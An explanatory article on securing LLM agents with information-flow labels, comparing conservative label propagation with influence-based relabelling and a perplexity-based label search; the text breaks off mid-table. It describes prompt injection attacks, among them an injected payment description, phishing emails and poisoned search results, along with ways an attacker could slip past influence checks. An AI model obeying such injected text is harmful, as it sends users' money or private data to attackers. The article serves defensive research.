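# Propagating security labels by estimated influence in LLM agents

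## Why does labelling every output with all of its inputs fail for AI agents?

Information-flow control methods secure a program by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label along as the program processes the data, and checking it before anything consequential happens. Researchers now apply these methods to LLM agents, which are programs that let a large language model (LLM) carry out tasks by calling external functions, or tools. The standard approach gives each result the strictest label among its inputs. This is safe, but with a language model it soon marks almost everything the agent produces as untrusted or private. Propagating labels by estimated influence is meant to reduce this problem by keeping only the labels of the inputs that the system estimates affected the result.

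### Agents, injected instructions and leaks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier tool calls and their results as one string of text, called its context.

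Nothing in that string forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as data. Text that a tool returns can therefore steer the agent, and an attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a payment app. An attacker, Mallory, sends the user a small sum and writes a command in the transfer's description. When the user later asks the agent about recent transactions, the tool returns the description, and the model follows the command and sends Mallory $100. The tool worked as its developers intended, and Mallory needed no more access to the app than any other customer.

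*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found attackers sending phishing emails with hidden instructions, to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading the emails.

Private data can escape through the same tool calls, because the arguments of a call often leave the user's control. For example, an email goes to its recipient and a search query goes to a website. A model that has seen a passport number can put it into any later call, either because injected text instructs it to or, with no attacker involved, because it misreads an ambiguous request. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes three related methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without any click by the victim.

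Developers can train models to resist injections or filter suspicious text, but neither guarantees protection. They can also ask the user to confirm every tool call, as OpenAI did for its GPTs, the custom agents it hosts. Zhong and colleagues note that constant confirmation requests tire people, who then approve bad ones without reading them. Information-flow control uses ordinary code outside the model to decide whether to allow a call, so the protection should hold even when an attacker has completely fooled the model.

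### Labels, joins and sinks

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) defined a set of security classes (now usually called labels), a relation specifying which class may flow into which, and an operator for combining classes. Work on agents mostly uses a small instance of this model, in which each label has two components. The integrity component (trusted or untrusted) records whether an attacker could have written the data, and the confidentiality component (public or private) records who may read it.

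Together they make four labels. The most permissive, (trusted, public), allows the most uses, and the most restrictive is (untrusted, private). The other two, (trusted, private) and (untrusted, public), lie between them, and neither is more restrictive than the other. Information may flow from any label to one at least as restrictive. Any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, which makes this order a lattice.

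The least upper bound of two labels is their join, written ⊔. It is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private).

Under Denning's rule, the result of a function f(a₁, …, aₙ) gets the label ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ), whatever f does. If a program could store a + b in a file where it may not store a, anyone could run it with b = 0 and obtain a. The result must therefore be at least as restricted as each operand. A restrictive label that passes from an input to values derived from it is called taint.

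Labels have an effect only at sinks, the actions where the program checks them. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for an agent. The agent may make a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if the call's label is trusted. It may send information out only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the information. People sometimes have good reason to override such a policy, either by treating private data as releasable (declassification) or by treating untrusted data as trusted (endorsement). Both are decisions about what to permit, whereas dropping a label because the data did not affect the result depends on a factual claim that can be wrong.

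Propagating security labels is meant to guarantee noninterference. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of work, explains this property by comparing two runs of a program. If the runs have the same public inputs but different private ones, an observer who sees only the public outputs must find no difference. Noninterference for integrity requires that changing the untrusted inputs not change the trusted outputs.

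Noninterference is a demanding standard because information also flows through choices. Take Denning's example, *if a = 0 then b := 0*, with b nonzero at the start. Anyone who later looks at b learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Similarly, if an agent sends an email only when a private message contains a certain word, the email reveals that the word was there, whatever the email says. Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers data passed directly into tool calls but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They argue that full noninterference would in practice forbid any tool that writes somewhere public once the agent had called a tool that may read private data.

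A method of propagating labels is sound if no output gets a label more permissive than the data it depends on allows. It is precise to the extent that it avoids giving outputs restrictive labels they do not need. A system that labels everything (untrusted, private) is sound but useless. Soundness also depends on the initial labels being correct. In one of their test cases, Zhong and colleagues found what looked like an injection inside text they had labelled trusted, so their method had no untrusted label to propagate from it.

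### A rent payment

A user asks an agent to pay this month's rent to a saved contact, and the agent looks up the contact. The agent's context also holds a stranger's email from an inbox check earlier in the session. A region is a labelled stretch of a context, whether a message, a document or a single field, and this context has three.

| Region | Label |
|---|---|
| The user's request | (trusted, public) |
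| The contact entry, with the landlord's account number | (trusted, private) |
| The stranger's email | (untrusted, public) |

The model asks for a payment of the right amount to the right account. The payment tool is a sink that accepts any label up to (trusted, private): the bank may see the account number, but untrusted text must have had no hand in the payment. Giving an output the join of everything the model read is conservative propagation, and here it yields

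(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private).

The sink requires trusted data, so the program blocks the payment. Without the email, the join would have been (trusted, private) and the rent payment would have gone through. If the email advertised garden furniture and the model would have written exactly the same call without it, the block is a false alarm. If the email said that the landlord had changed banks and the model believed it, the same block would have saved the user's money. The join is the same in both cases because conservative propagation uses only the labels of what the model read, not what the model did with it.

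### Why the rule costs so much more with a language model

In an ordinary program, the email would not taint the payment, because it would be stored in a variable that the payment code never reads.

Labels computed at run time have long tended to spread too far. Once a program has branched on a private value, everything it does afterwards might reveal that value, so the program's label has to stay high. Sabelfeld and Myers call this steady rise label creep, and judge that it makes purely run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. They survey static analysis as a remedy. A compiler examines every path through the code before it runs, and can establish that the statements after a branch will run whichever way the branch goes, so they don't need to inherit its label.

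A language model has no such code to examine. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, information moves from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another through attention, a weighted reading of the earlier text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, a study of how data flows through calls to language models, observe that attention gives every input at least a little weight, and that an input with very little weight can still determine the output. Any token in the context could therefore have affected any token the model wrote, and none can be ruled out the way a variable can when the code never mentions it. A sound rule must then give the output every input's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats label propagation through LLMs as an open problem, for which this is the only assumption currently available.

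Costa and colleagues describe a basic planner that labels every output with all of its inputs. A planner is the component that decides at each step whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. This one keeps a single label for the whole conversation. When a message arrives, the planner adds it to the conversation and replaces the stored label with the join of that label and the message's own. The model's response inherits the conversation's label, and if the response is a tool call, so do the choice of tool and every argument. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label and the labels of whatever the tool read, and is then added to the conversation. No step makes the conversation's label more permissive. Costa and colleagues write that giving model responses the whole conversation's label is "sound but may be overly conservative".

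Denning described an early precedent for this design, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, in which the label of a process was the join of the labels of every object it had read. Conservative propagation labels an agent in the same way.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of this labelling with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, paired with injection attacks. Policy checks reduced the number of successful injections against the basic planner from 152 to zero. But they also reduced the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack messaging setting, and from 75.0% to 37.0% in office work. Only the travel setting avoided such a drop, because most of its tools could run on untrusted data as long as no private data leaked.

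These figures overstate what better propagation could recover. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A payment made this way depends on untrusted text, so even a perfect estimate of influence would leave it blocked. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built in response, mostly keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context instead of estimating its influence.

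Unused input is not especially common in a single call. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the values inserted into prompts did not reach the output. Most of what a programmer puts into a prompt is there for a reason. An agent's context, however, accumulates whatever its tools return, so one unused email taints every later step.

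Taint also spreads between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents under conservative propagation, without a language model, and counted the tool calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. Sparse networks did worse because messages had to pass through intermediate agents, which became tainted. Even an ideal layout, with a direct link between every two agents that needed one, did not stop the spread. Some spread was certain because the simulation had no way to lower a label, but the results show that rearranging the agents removes little of the problem.

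### Relabelling only and regeneration

An influence estimator is a method for estimating whether an input is relevant to an output, such as whether the stranger's email is relevant to the rent payment. It may remove regions and rerun the model, inspect the model's attention or gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to each input), or use a second model as a judge. If the estimator finds the email irrelevant, the program can respond in two ways, and much of the scheme's security depends on which one it uses.

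If the system only relabels the payment call, it keeps the call the model has already written and removes the email's label from it. The call becomes (trusted, private) and passes the check. Its safety then depends entirely on the estimate of the email's influence. If the email changed the account number and the estimator missed it, the attacker's payment goes out marked as trusted.

Regeneration deletes the email from the context, runs the model again on only the request and the contact entry, and returns only the new output. The estimate determines which text the model sees in the second run, and the label comes from that text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), who use this method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that a mistaken or manipulated estimate therefore cannot produce an unsafe label, a claim that needs separate examination. A mistake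 can certainly spoil the answer, though. If the estimator wrongly discards the contact entry, the agent has no account number to pay. Regeneration also requires another run of the model, and the new output may differ from the one the estimator examined.

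## What does it mean for an input to have influenced an output?

Before a system can drop the stranger's email from the label of the rent payment, its designers have to decide what "did not influence" means. Noninterference defines it over every email the stranger might have sent, while influence estimators work with the one that arrived. Some estimators measure whether the payment changes when the email is absent, some whether the email alone would produce the payment, and some how much the email changes the payment's probability. These measures often disagree, so whether a label is correct can depend on which one is used.

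### Dependence, necessity, sufficiency and degree

Treat the model as a function f of one region x and the rest of the context r. In the sense of noninterference, the output does not depend on the region if

f(x, r) = f(x′, r) for every x, x′ and r.

Models often choose each token at random from a probability distribution. In that case the two sides are distributions over outputs, and they have to be equal. (Mutual information, a statistical measure, replaces this all-or-nothing condition with an average over likely inputs.)

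For a single run, a region is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if the model gives the same output from that region without the others. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where one text states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Both texts are necessary and neither is sufficient. The paper also describes the reverse case, where a web page gives April 22, 2025 as the start of a television season and an injected instruction tells the model to output that date. Either text alone would produce the answer, so both are sufficient and neither is necessary.

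In practice, too, an input can have much more of one property than the other. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages of background, and uses several methods to rank the passages by influence. With Qwen3-32B and ContextCite, a widely used method, the top-ranked passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added, but removing that passage lost only 7% of that gain.

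Degree is the usual thing to compute, because a model's probabilities are finer-grained than a yes or no. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, a defence against prompt injection, define the influence of a region X on a tool call Y in a context C as

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

This is leave-one-out influence. To compute it, the program feeds the existing call Y to the model with and without X in the context, rather than having the model write a new call, and reads off the probability of each token. The log-probability of the call is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

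Suppose the rent payment has a probability of 0.98. If removing the garden-furniture email leaves it at 0.98, the email's influence is zero. If the email had announced a new account and the model relied on it, removing the email might cut the probability of a payment to that account from 0.98 to 0.001, an influence of 6.9 (using natural logarithms).

Values in between need a threshold. A fall from 0.98 to 0.60 gives an influence of 0.49, but a model that always picks the most likely token would still write the same call, so the email had some influence by degree but was not necessary. Long calls also tend to accumulate larger differences, which Kim and colleagues correct by dividing by the number of tokens. This averaging can hide a large change in a single token. If removing a region cuts the probability of one digit, perhaps in the account number, from 0.99 to 0.01, the influence is 4.6,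 but averaged over a call of 40 tokens it is only 0.11.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) encountered the same dilution in *Cited but Unused*, when they tried to detect whether a model had taken a value, such as a date, from retrieved passages or from memory. Measuring at the disputed token worked better than averaging over its sentence on all six models they tried, though the gain was statistically significant on only three.

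### Shapley values and ContextCite

Leave-one-out considers only removals from the full context. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of a region over every subset S of the other regions:

φ(X) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with X) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of regions and v(S) is the log-probability of the fixed output when the context contains only S. The weighted sum equals the average gain in v when X is added, taken over every order in which the regions can be added one at a time. The values of all regions sum to the effect of the whole context. An exact calculation needs every subset, more than a million for 20 regions, so in practice programs sample a limited number of orders.

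*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) gave the name "context attribution" to the problem of finding the parts of a context that led a model to a particular statement. It distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a page, the page caused the error even though nothing on it supports what the model wrote. Labels should propagate from the sources that cause a statement, since an untrusted page should still taint the result when the model misreads it.

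ContextCite makes random copies of the context, in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. A penalty in the fitting pushes most weights to zero, and each sentence's weight is its score. Few runs are needed because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, though this still takes 32 times the compute of producing the response. In tests with prompt injections, the injected text received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

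Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the computation required. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which subset to test next, and needs up to 30% fewer model queries for similar or better quality. Wang and colleagues score large groups of texts, discard the weakest groups and split the rest, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of texts. Even so, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that their method takes hundreds of seconds per response, which is acceptable when investigating an attack afterwards but too slow before every tool call.

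*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out value can depend only on the error one accepts, not on the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly as tokens are gradually suppressed, and the method needs access to the model's internals because it differentiates through the model. The paper tests the method on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Reducing the number of runs does not, however, fix a flaw in leave-one-out values that matters a great deal for security.

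### When two pages state the same fact

Suppose the landlord's contact entry has no account number, and the agent finds one on two untrusted web pages, A and B, which agree. The probability of the payment call might be:

| Pages in the context | Probability of the call |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.97 |
| B only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

Removing page A gives an influence of log(0.98/0.97), about 0.01, and removing page B gives the same. If the system ignores anything below 0.1, it drops the labels of both pages and marks the call as trusted. Yet removing both pages gives log(0.98/0.01), or 4.58, because without them the agent would almost certainly not make the call. An attacker who can publish one false page can usually publish a second, and could use the pair to get a call marked as trusted.

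Philosophers who study actual causation (what caused a particular event, rather than such events in general) call this overdetermination. Their stock example is a victim hit by two bullets, either of which would have killed. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition handles such cases by testing whether the outcome depends on a factor when other circumstances are changed. With B absent, the payment depends on A (0.97 against 0.01), so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. Halpern's later version of the definition treats A and B together as the cause and each as a part of it. The taint should stay under either version.

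Wang and colleagues formalise the same situation as an "existence game", in which the model gives an output exactly when at least one text from some set is present. They inserted a malicious instruction five times at random places in long documents, then counted how many of the affected passages each method found. Leave-one-out found 13–18%, sampled Shapley values 55–63% and their own method 77–84%. Testing each passage by itself found 77–83% in about a hundredth of the time. This is expected when every copy is sufficient, but the same test would fail on the Alice and Charlie example.

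Shapley values do better here because they include the subsets in which the other copy is missing. In the payment example, each page gets 2.29, well above the threshold. But copies share the credit, so with 46 interchangeable pages and the same total effect, each would get just under 0.1, and the system would again drop every label. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports this sharing in ContextCite. When a document contained a copy of the relevant fact, the passage that annotators had marked as the evidence scored about a third as high as such passages did when there was no copy.

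Yuan and colleagues also found that, in one benchmark of questions about long documents, about a fifth of the questions rested on a fact that also appeared outside the marked evidence, for instance in a chart and again in the text. They then took questions with such copies that models answered correctly. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when they masked the marked evidence but became wrong when they masked every known copy. Searching for copies automatically is a partial remedy, since their detector found only about half of the pages that contained one.

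A system that propagates labels can remove all untrusted regions at once, without finding the copies. In the payment example this gives 4.58, and the untrusted label stays. Siddiqui and colleagues use this kind of test. For each label they consider giving the output, they keep only the documents that label permits and compare the result with the one from the full context. The test cannot identify which page the model used, but the label doesn't depend on that. It also needs far fewer runs than testing each region separately, because a context usually has many more regions than labels.

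The test has to remove every input whose label the system is about to drop. Suppose one copy of a salary figure is in a file restricted to the personnel department and another is in a file restricted to finance. Removing either file alone doesn't change the output, but a system that dropped both restrictions because of these two tests would repeat the original mistake. Under the rule of Siddiqui and colleagues, a public label is tested with both files absent, and it fails. The personnel label and the finance label each pass, and the application has to choose between them.

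If the trusted contact entry also contained the account number, removing both web pages would not change the payment, so the system would drop their label. The pages could still count as causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Dropping the label is usually acceptable for integrity, because the trusted entry alone would have led to the same payment.

### Supplying content and steering a choice

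An email can affect an agent's payment by supplying the account number or by influencing whether the agent pays at all. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first explicit content propagation and the second implicit control influence.

Searching a tool call for text from the untrusted source can detect some influence, such as an account number copied digit by digit. It works less well when the model paraphrases, as in one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, where a web page induces an agent to reword a confidential patient note in a memo. Control influence may leave no matching text. In another of their cases, a poisoned search result contains a statement that all results must go to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent calls an upload tool where it would normally have run the code. They present this as an attack that leaves no trace in the data,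 but a text search would catch it because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the call. The text search would have found nothing if the search result had only contained a recommendation to upload first and the address had come from the user's own settings.

Text matching is hardest when an input causes the agent not to act. If the agent does not make a payment because an email said the bank was closed for maintenance, there is no tool call whose arguments a program could compare with the email.

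Removal tests can detect steering if they score the agent's choice of what to do. Kim and colleagues' formula covers the tool's name as well as its arguments, so it would detect a search result that changed which tool the agent called. When the agent makes no call, the program has to score the model's decision to stop, because scoring only tool calls would skip that step.

Influence can also pass through the model's own earlier text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from the context, but their method scores each statement given the text before it. Removing the source therefore hardly affects the second sentence, which the model can work out from the first. An agent that summarises an email and then acts on its own summary creates the same problem on a larger scale. *Explaining the Reasoning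 of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces influence through these intermediate steps and adds up the paths back to the prompt. A simpler remedy is to have the summary inherit the email's untrusted label when the model writes it, so that removing all untrusted regions removes the summary too.

### Why one run cannot establish noninterference

All of these tests start from the actual input. Removing the furniture email compares it with only one alternative, its absence. Noninterference covers every alternative, including an email announcing that the landlord has changed banks. Removing the furniture email can therefore leave a payment unchanged even if replacing it with another email would have redirected the payment.

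The narrower finding may be enough for integrity, because if the agent would have made the same payment without the email, the stranger did not alter it. It is not enough for confidentiality. Suppose the agent reads the user's private mail and would switch accounts if the landlord had asked it to. Anyone who sees a payment to the old account learns that the mail contained no such request. Removing the mail would not change the payment in this run, but the payment still reveals something about the mail, just as the unchanged variable reveals information in Denning's example.

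Abbas and colleagues measured how often an input that seems unnecessary would change the output if it held a different value. They replaced a value, such as a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model the question again. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, so removing the passages would suggest that they had no influence on those claims. But when the passages contained a different value, the model gave that value instead in 191 of the 220 cases. The model's memory had the same role here as page B, and no labelling system can remove that memory from the context.

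Changing a value therefore reveals dependence that deletion misses, but like deletion, it tests only one alternative at a time, and the choice of alternative affects the result. Among the cases Abbas and colleagues could classify, the same model kept its original answer in 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A tester who tried only the implausible dates would have concluded too often that the passages had no influence.

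## How does the search for a smaller sufficient context work?

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025; first posted October 2024) searches for the most permissive label under which the model would still probably have written the same answer. It then deletes every document that this label rules out and runs the model again on the rest.

### Scoring a smaller context

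The search starts with a query x, a context C of labelled documents, and the answer y that the model generated from both. For any label L, the subcontext C(L) contains the documents whose labels are L or more permissive. C(trusted) therefore contains only the trusted documents, while C(untrusted) contains all of them, because an output labelled untrusted may also depend on trusted data. The search always keeps the query.

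To score a subcontext, the program feeds y back to the model and computes its perplexity,

PP(y | x, C) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₖ | x, C, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens in y and the sum runs over all of them. This is one divided by the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. The utility of a context is the negative of the perplexity, so a context that makes y more likely has a higher utility. A label L′ is λ-similar to the label of the full context if

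PP(y | x, C(L′)) − PP(y | x, C) ≤ λ.

The developer chooses the tolerance λ, which limits how much less likely the answer may become.

One of Siddiqui and colleagues' test conversations shows how this works with two labels. A user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns two results. A trusted source gives approximately 8.4 million as of 2021, and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. Conservative propagation would mark this answer as untrusted. To find out whether it could be trusted, the program deletes the untrusted result and scores the same answer again. The paper doesn't give the probabilities for this case, but they might be:

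| What the model reads | Geometric mean of token probabilities | Perplexity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| The trusted result only | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| The trusted result only, if it had not mentioned the population | 0.40 | 2.50 |

With λ = 0.2, the trusted label passes because perplexity rises by only 0.08. If the trusted source had not mentioned the population, the rise would have been 1.25 and the answer would have stayed untrusted.

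### Searching through the labels

With more than two labels, the program needs an order in which to try them. The search, called Algorithm 1 in the paper, starts from the join of all the documents' labels and tests the labels one step more permissive. If a label fails, the search skips it and all the more permissive labels beneath it. Otherwise, it tests those labels next. A label that passes when nothing beneath it does becomes part of the result. Every test compares with the full context, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed over several steps.

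The result can contain several labels, as in an example from the paper's synthetic data. Document A gives person 1's social security number and date of birth. Document B gives person 2's social security number, C gives person 2's date of birth, and D gives both. The question asks for all four details. Each document has its own label, and ABC stands for the join of the labels of A, B and C.

Starting from ABCD, the search finds that ABC, ABD and ACD pass. BCD fails because nothing in it describes person 1. Each pair within ABC lacks at least one detail, so the search adds ABC to the result. Of the pairs within ABD and ACD, only AD passes. Neither A nor D is enough alone, so the search adds AD too. Someone cleared to read A, B and C may not be allowed to read D, so neither label is more permissive than the other.

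Proposition 1 in the paper states that the search returns all the minimal λ-similar labels if utility is monotonic, meaning that moving to a more restrictive label, and so adding documents, never makes y less likely. A λ-similar label is minimal if no more permissive label beneath it is also λ-similar. Monotonicity justifies abandoning everything beneath a failed label, because no part of an insufficient context can be sufficient.

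Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that language models typically violate this assumption. Suppose a public web page gives an office's opening hours, an internal memo gives different hours, and a secret file records that the office withdrew the memo. With all three documents, the perplexity of the correct answer might be 1.20. Without the secret file, the memo misleads the model and perplexity rises to 2.00. With the public page alone, it is 1.25. The search tests the internal label first and stops when that test fails, so the answer stays secret although the public page was enough. This makes the labeling less precise, since the output keeps a stricter label than it needs. It can't happen with only two labels, because there is no label below the one alternative.

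Several other studies provide evidence against monotonicity. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that models solved far fewer of them. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured the effect on the correct answer directly. When they put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the model's raw score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers, which also didn't mention Germany or any city, lowered it by 2.3.

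Misleading text has a larger effect, which varies with its position. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a correct passage and a false one, using questions that each model had answered correctly with the correct passage alone. The models switched to the false answer in 21.0% of cases overall, 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second. A context's utility therefore depends on the order of its documents as well as on which documents it contains, and a label does not record that order.

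### Four steps ending in a new answer

The search returns labels, and a wrapper around it turns them into a labelled answer:

1. Run the model on the query and the full context to get y.
2. Compute the join of all the documents' labels, and run Algorithm 1 to find the λ-similar labels.
3. Choose one of them, L′, by whatever criteria suit the application, and run the model on the query and C(L′) to get a new answer y′.
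4. Return y′ with the label L′.

Siddiqui and colleagues base their safety claim on the wrapper discarding y. The search tests only whether y would still have been fairly likely with the smaller context, not how good y′ is.

If the required label is known in advance, the application can skip the search and retrieve only the documents that label permits. The search is useful when nobody knows yet how the answer will be used. Siddiqui and colleagues give the examples of a cache that stores answers for later users, where a more permissive label lets more people reuse an answer, and an email that recipients may forward to others.

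### What the average over tokens hides

Perplexity averages over tokens, so in a long output it can hide a change in a single critical token, as Kim and colleagues' averaged influence score can. Suppose an agent writes a 100-token payment instruction with a perplexity of 1.30. It took one token of the account number from an untrusted email. When the program removes the email, that token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, while the other 99 stay the same. The token's log-probability falls by log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, and the average over 100 tokens by 0.045. The new perplexity is

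1.30 × exp(0.045) ≈ 1.36.

The rise of 0.06 is well within a tolerance of 0.2, so the trusted label passes, even though without the email the model would almost certainly have written a different account number. With three such tokens, the perplexity would rise to 1.49 and the label would still pass, but a fourth would make it fail. In an output of 31 tokens or fewer, one such token would have been enough to make it fail.

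The wrapper would then write a new instruction without using the email, probably with the old account number, whereas relabelling alone would let the changed payment through.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a general result of this kind for a wide class of transformers that copy strings of bits. If such a model can confidently copy one string however long it gets, there are other strings it copies wrongly, and the perplexity of the wrong copies gets arbitrarily close to that of the correct ones as the strings grow. They tested this with strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a single 1, on a small model trained to copy and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. On both models, the two perplexities converged as the strings grew, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The proof relies mainly on the fact that perplexity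 averages over tokens.

A limit on how far the probability of any single token may fall would catch the changed account number, but it would also reject contexts in which the model would merely have written "about" instead of "approximately". If the output is a tool call with named arguments, a developer could apply this stricter limit only to important fields, such as account numbers and addresses.

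### How many runs the search needs

The number of model calls never exceeds the number of labels in the lattice. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the search needs one extra scoring pass, and the wrapper needs one more run to write the new answer. If the labels form a single chain from public to secret, the search moves along the chain and stops at the first failure.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation these calls need. The first is to sort the documents by label, with the most permissive first. Each smaller context is then the beginning of a larger one, so the model can reuse the stored results of reading the part they share. This order also puts trusted text before untrusted text, which was the less harmful order in the MisleadQA tests whenever the false passage was the untrusted one. The second is to add up the log-probabilities while scoring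 the answer and stop once the loss is certain to exceed the tolerance.

In the worst case, however, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of documents. If each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations. Siddiqui and colleagues expect typical queries to require testing only a small share of these, because few labels are present or because utility soon drops below the tolerance. Utility does not drop soon if most of the documents are irrelevant. Suppose an answer needs two of the 14 documents. A search that removes one document at a time has to test the 4,096 combinations that contain both, all of which pass, and the 8,192 that lack exactly one of the two, for a total of 12,288 tests.

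The paper's other variant avoids most of these calls with a k-nearest-neighbours language model, or kNN-LM. For every position in every document, the program stores the model's internal representation of the text so far and the token that comes next. The documents are not included in the prompt. When the model writes an answer, the program looks up the stored positions that most resemble the current text, and their next tokens form a second probability distribution. The final prediction mixes this distribution with the model's own, in equal parts in the main tests. To test a smaller context, the program leaves some documents out of the lookup, without running the model again. The whole search needs only one extra model call per query, but this variant was much less accurate.

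### Results on Llama-2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. The results are now mainly of historical interest. No suitable test data existed, so they built three datasets.

The synthetic set consists of 128 documents with invented social security numbers and birth dates, and 64 questions like the one about documents A to D. For each question, the context held 14 documents, including all those needed to answer it. An exact match meant finding every minimal label and no others. The baseline was introspection, where the program asks the model which documents influenced the answer.

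| Method | Exact match, 7B | Exact match, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity search | 85.94% | 85.94% |
| kNN-LM | 53.12% | 57.81% |
| Introspection | 1.59% | 12.70% |

With the smaller model, introspection found the right set of labels for one of 63 questions (one more question served as a worked example in the prompt). Siddiqui and colleagues treat introspection's scores as a lower bound because they depend heavily on the wording of the request. The perplexity search did equally well with both models, which suggests that a small model could label the output of a larger one.

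The search alone reached about 81% exact match. The documents all had the same format, so even an irrelevant one helped the model phrase its answer and made the target answer more likely. The search therefore kept some documents that contributed nothing else. To correct this, the program computed a Shapley value for each label, here the average fall in perplexity when that label's documents are present. It then rejected any combination that included a label whose value was below a second threshold. This raised exact match to 86%, but made almost no difference on the simpler news data.

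Each pair in the news set has a high-integrity and a low-integrity article on the same subject, both taken from an existing fake-news collection. In one pair, both articles report price cuts on iPads, but only the low-integrity one says that the iPhone will come in five fruit-inspired colours. Answering a question about those colours requires the low-integrity article, while answering one about the new red iPhone doesn't. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions for 240 pairs. In 647 cases, the high-integrity article alone was enough, so a better method could improve on the conservative label.

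When the context was certain to include the relevant articles, the search with the 7B model improved about 57% of these 647 labels, but about 23% of all the labels it made more permissive should have stayed restrictive. With the 70B model, the search improved fewer labels (39%), and a smaller share of its more permissive labels were wrong (19%). When an ordinary similarity search chose the articles, the 7B model improved 50% of the labels, and 30% of those it made more permissive were wrong.

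The 7B model's exact-match score of 74.69% is lower than the 81% a program would get by always returning the conservative label, which is correct on the 2,818 questions where no improvement was possible.

In both these datasets, the search scored the correct answer supplied with the data instead of one the model had written. This kept the model's mistakes from affecting the search, so the scores reflect better conditions than an agent would meet.

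The agent set is more realistic but very small. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 conversations by hand, in which an assistant searches the web, a mailbox or a calendar and gets back documents of high or low integrity. The low-integrity document was redundant or irrelevant in 20 of them, so the label could improve, and it was necessary for the answer in the other 20. Here the search scored answers the model had written, with λ set to 0.2.

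| Model and method | Labels improved, of the 20 possible | Upgrades that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
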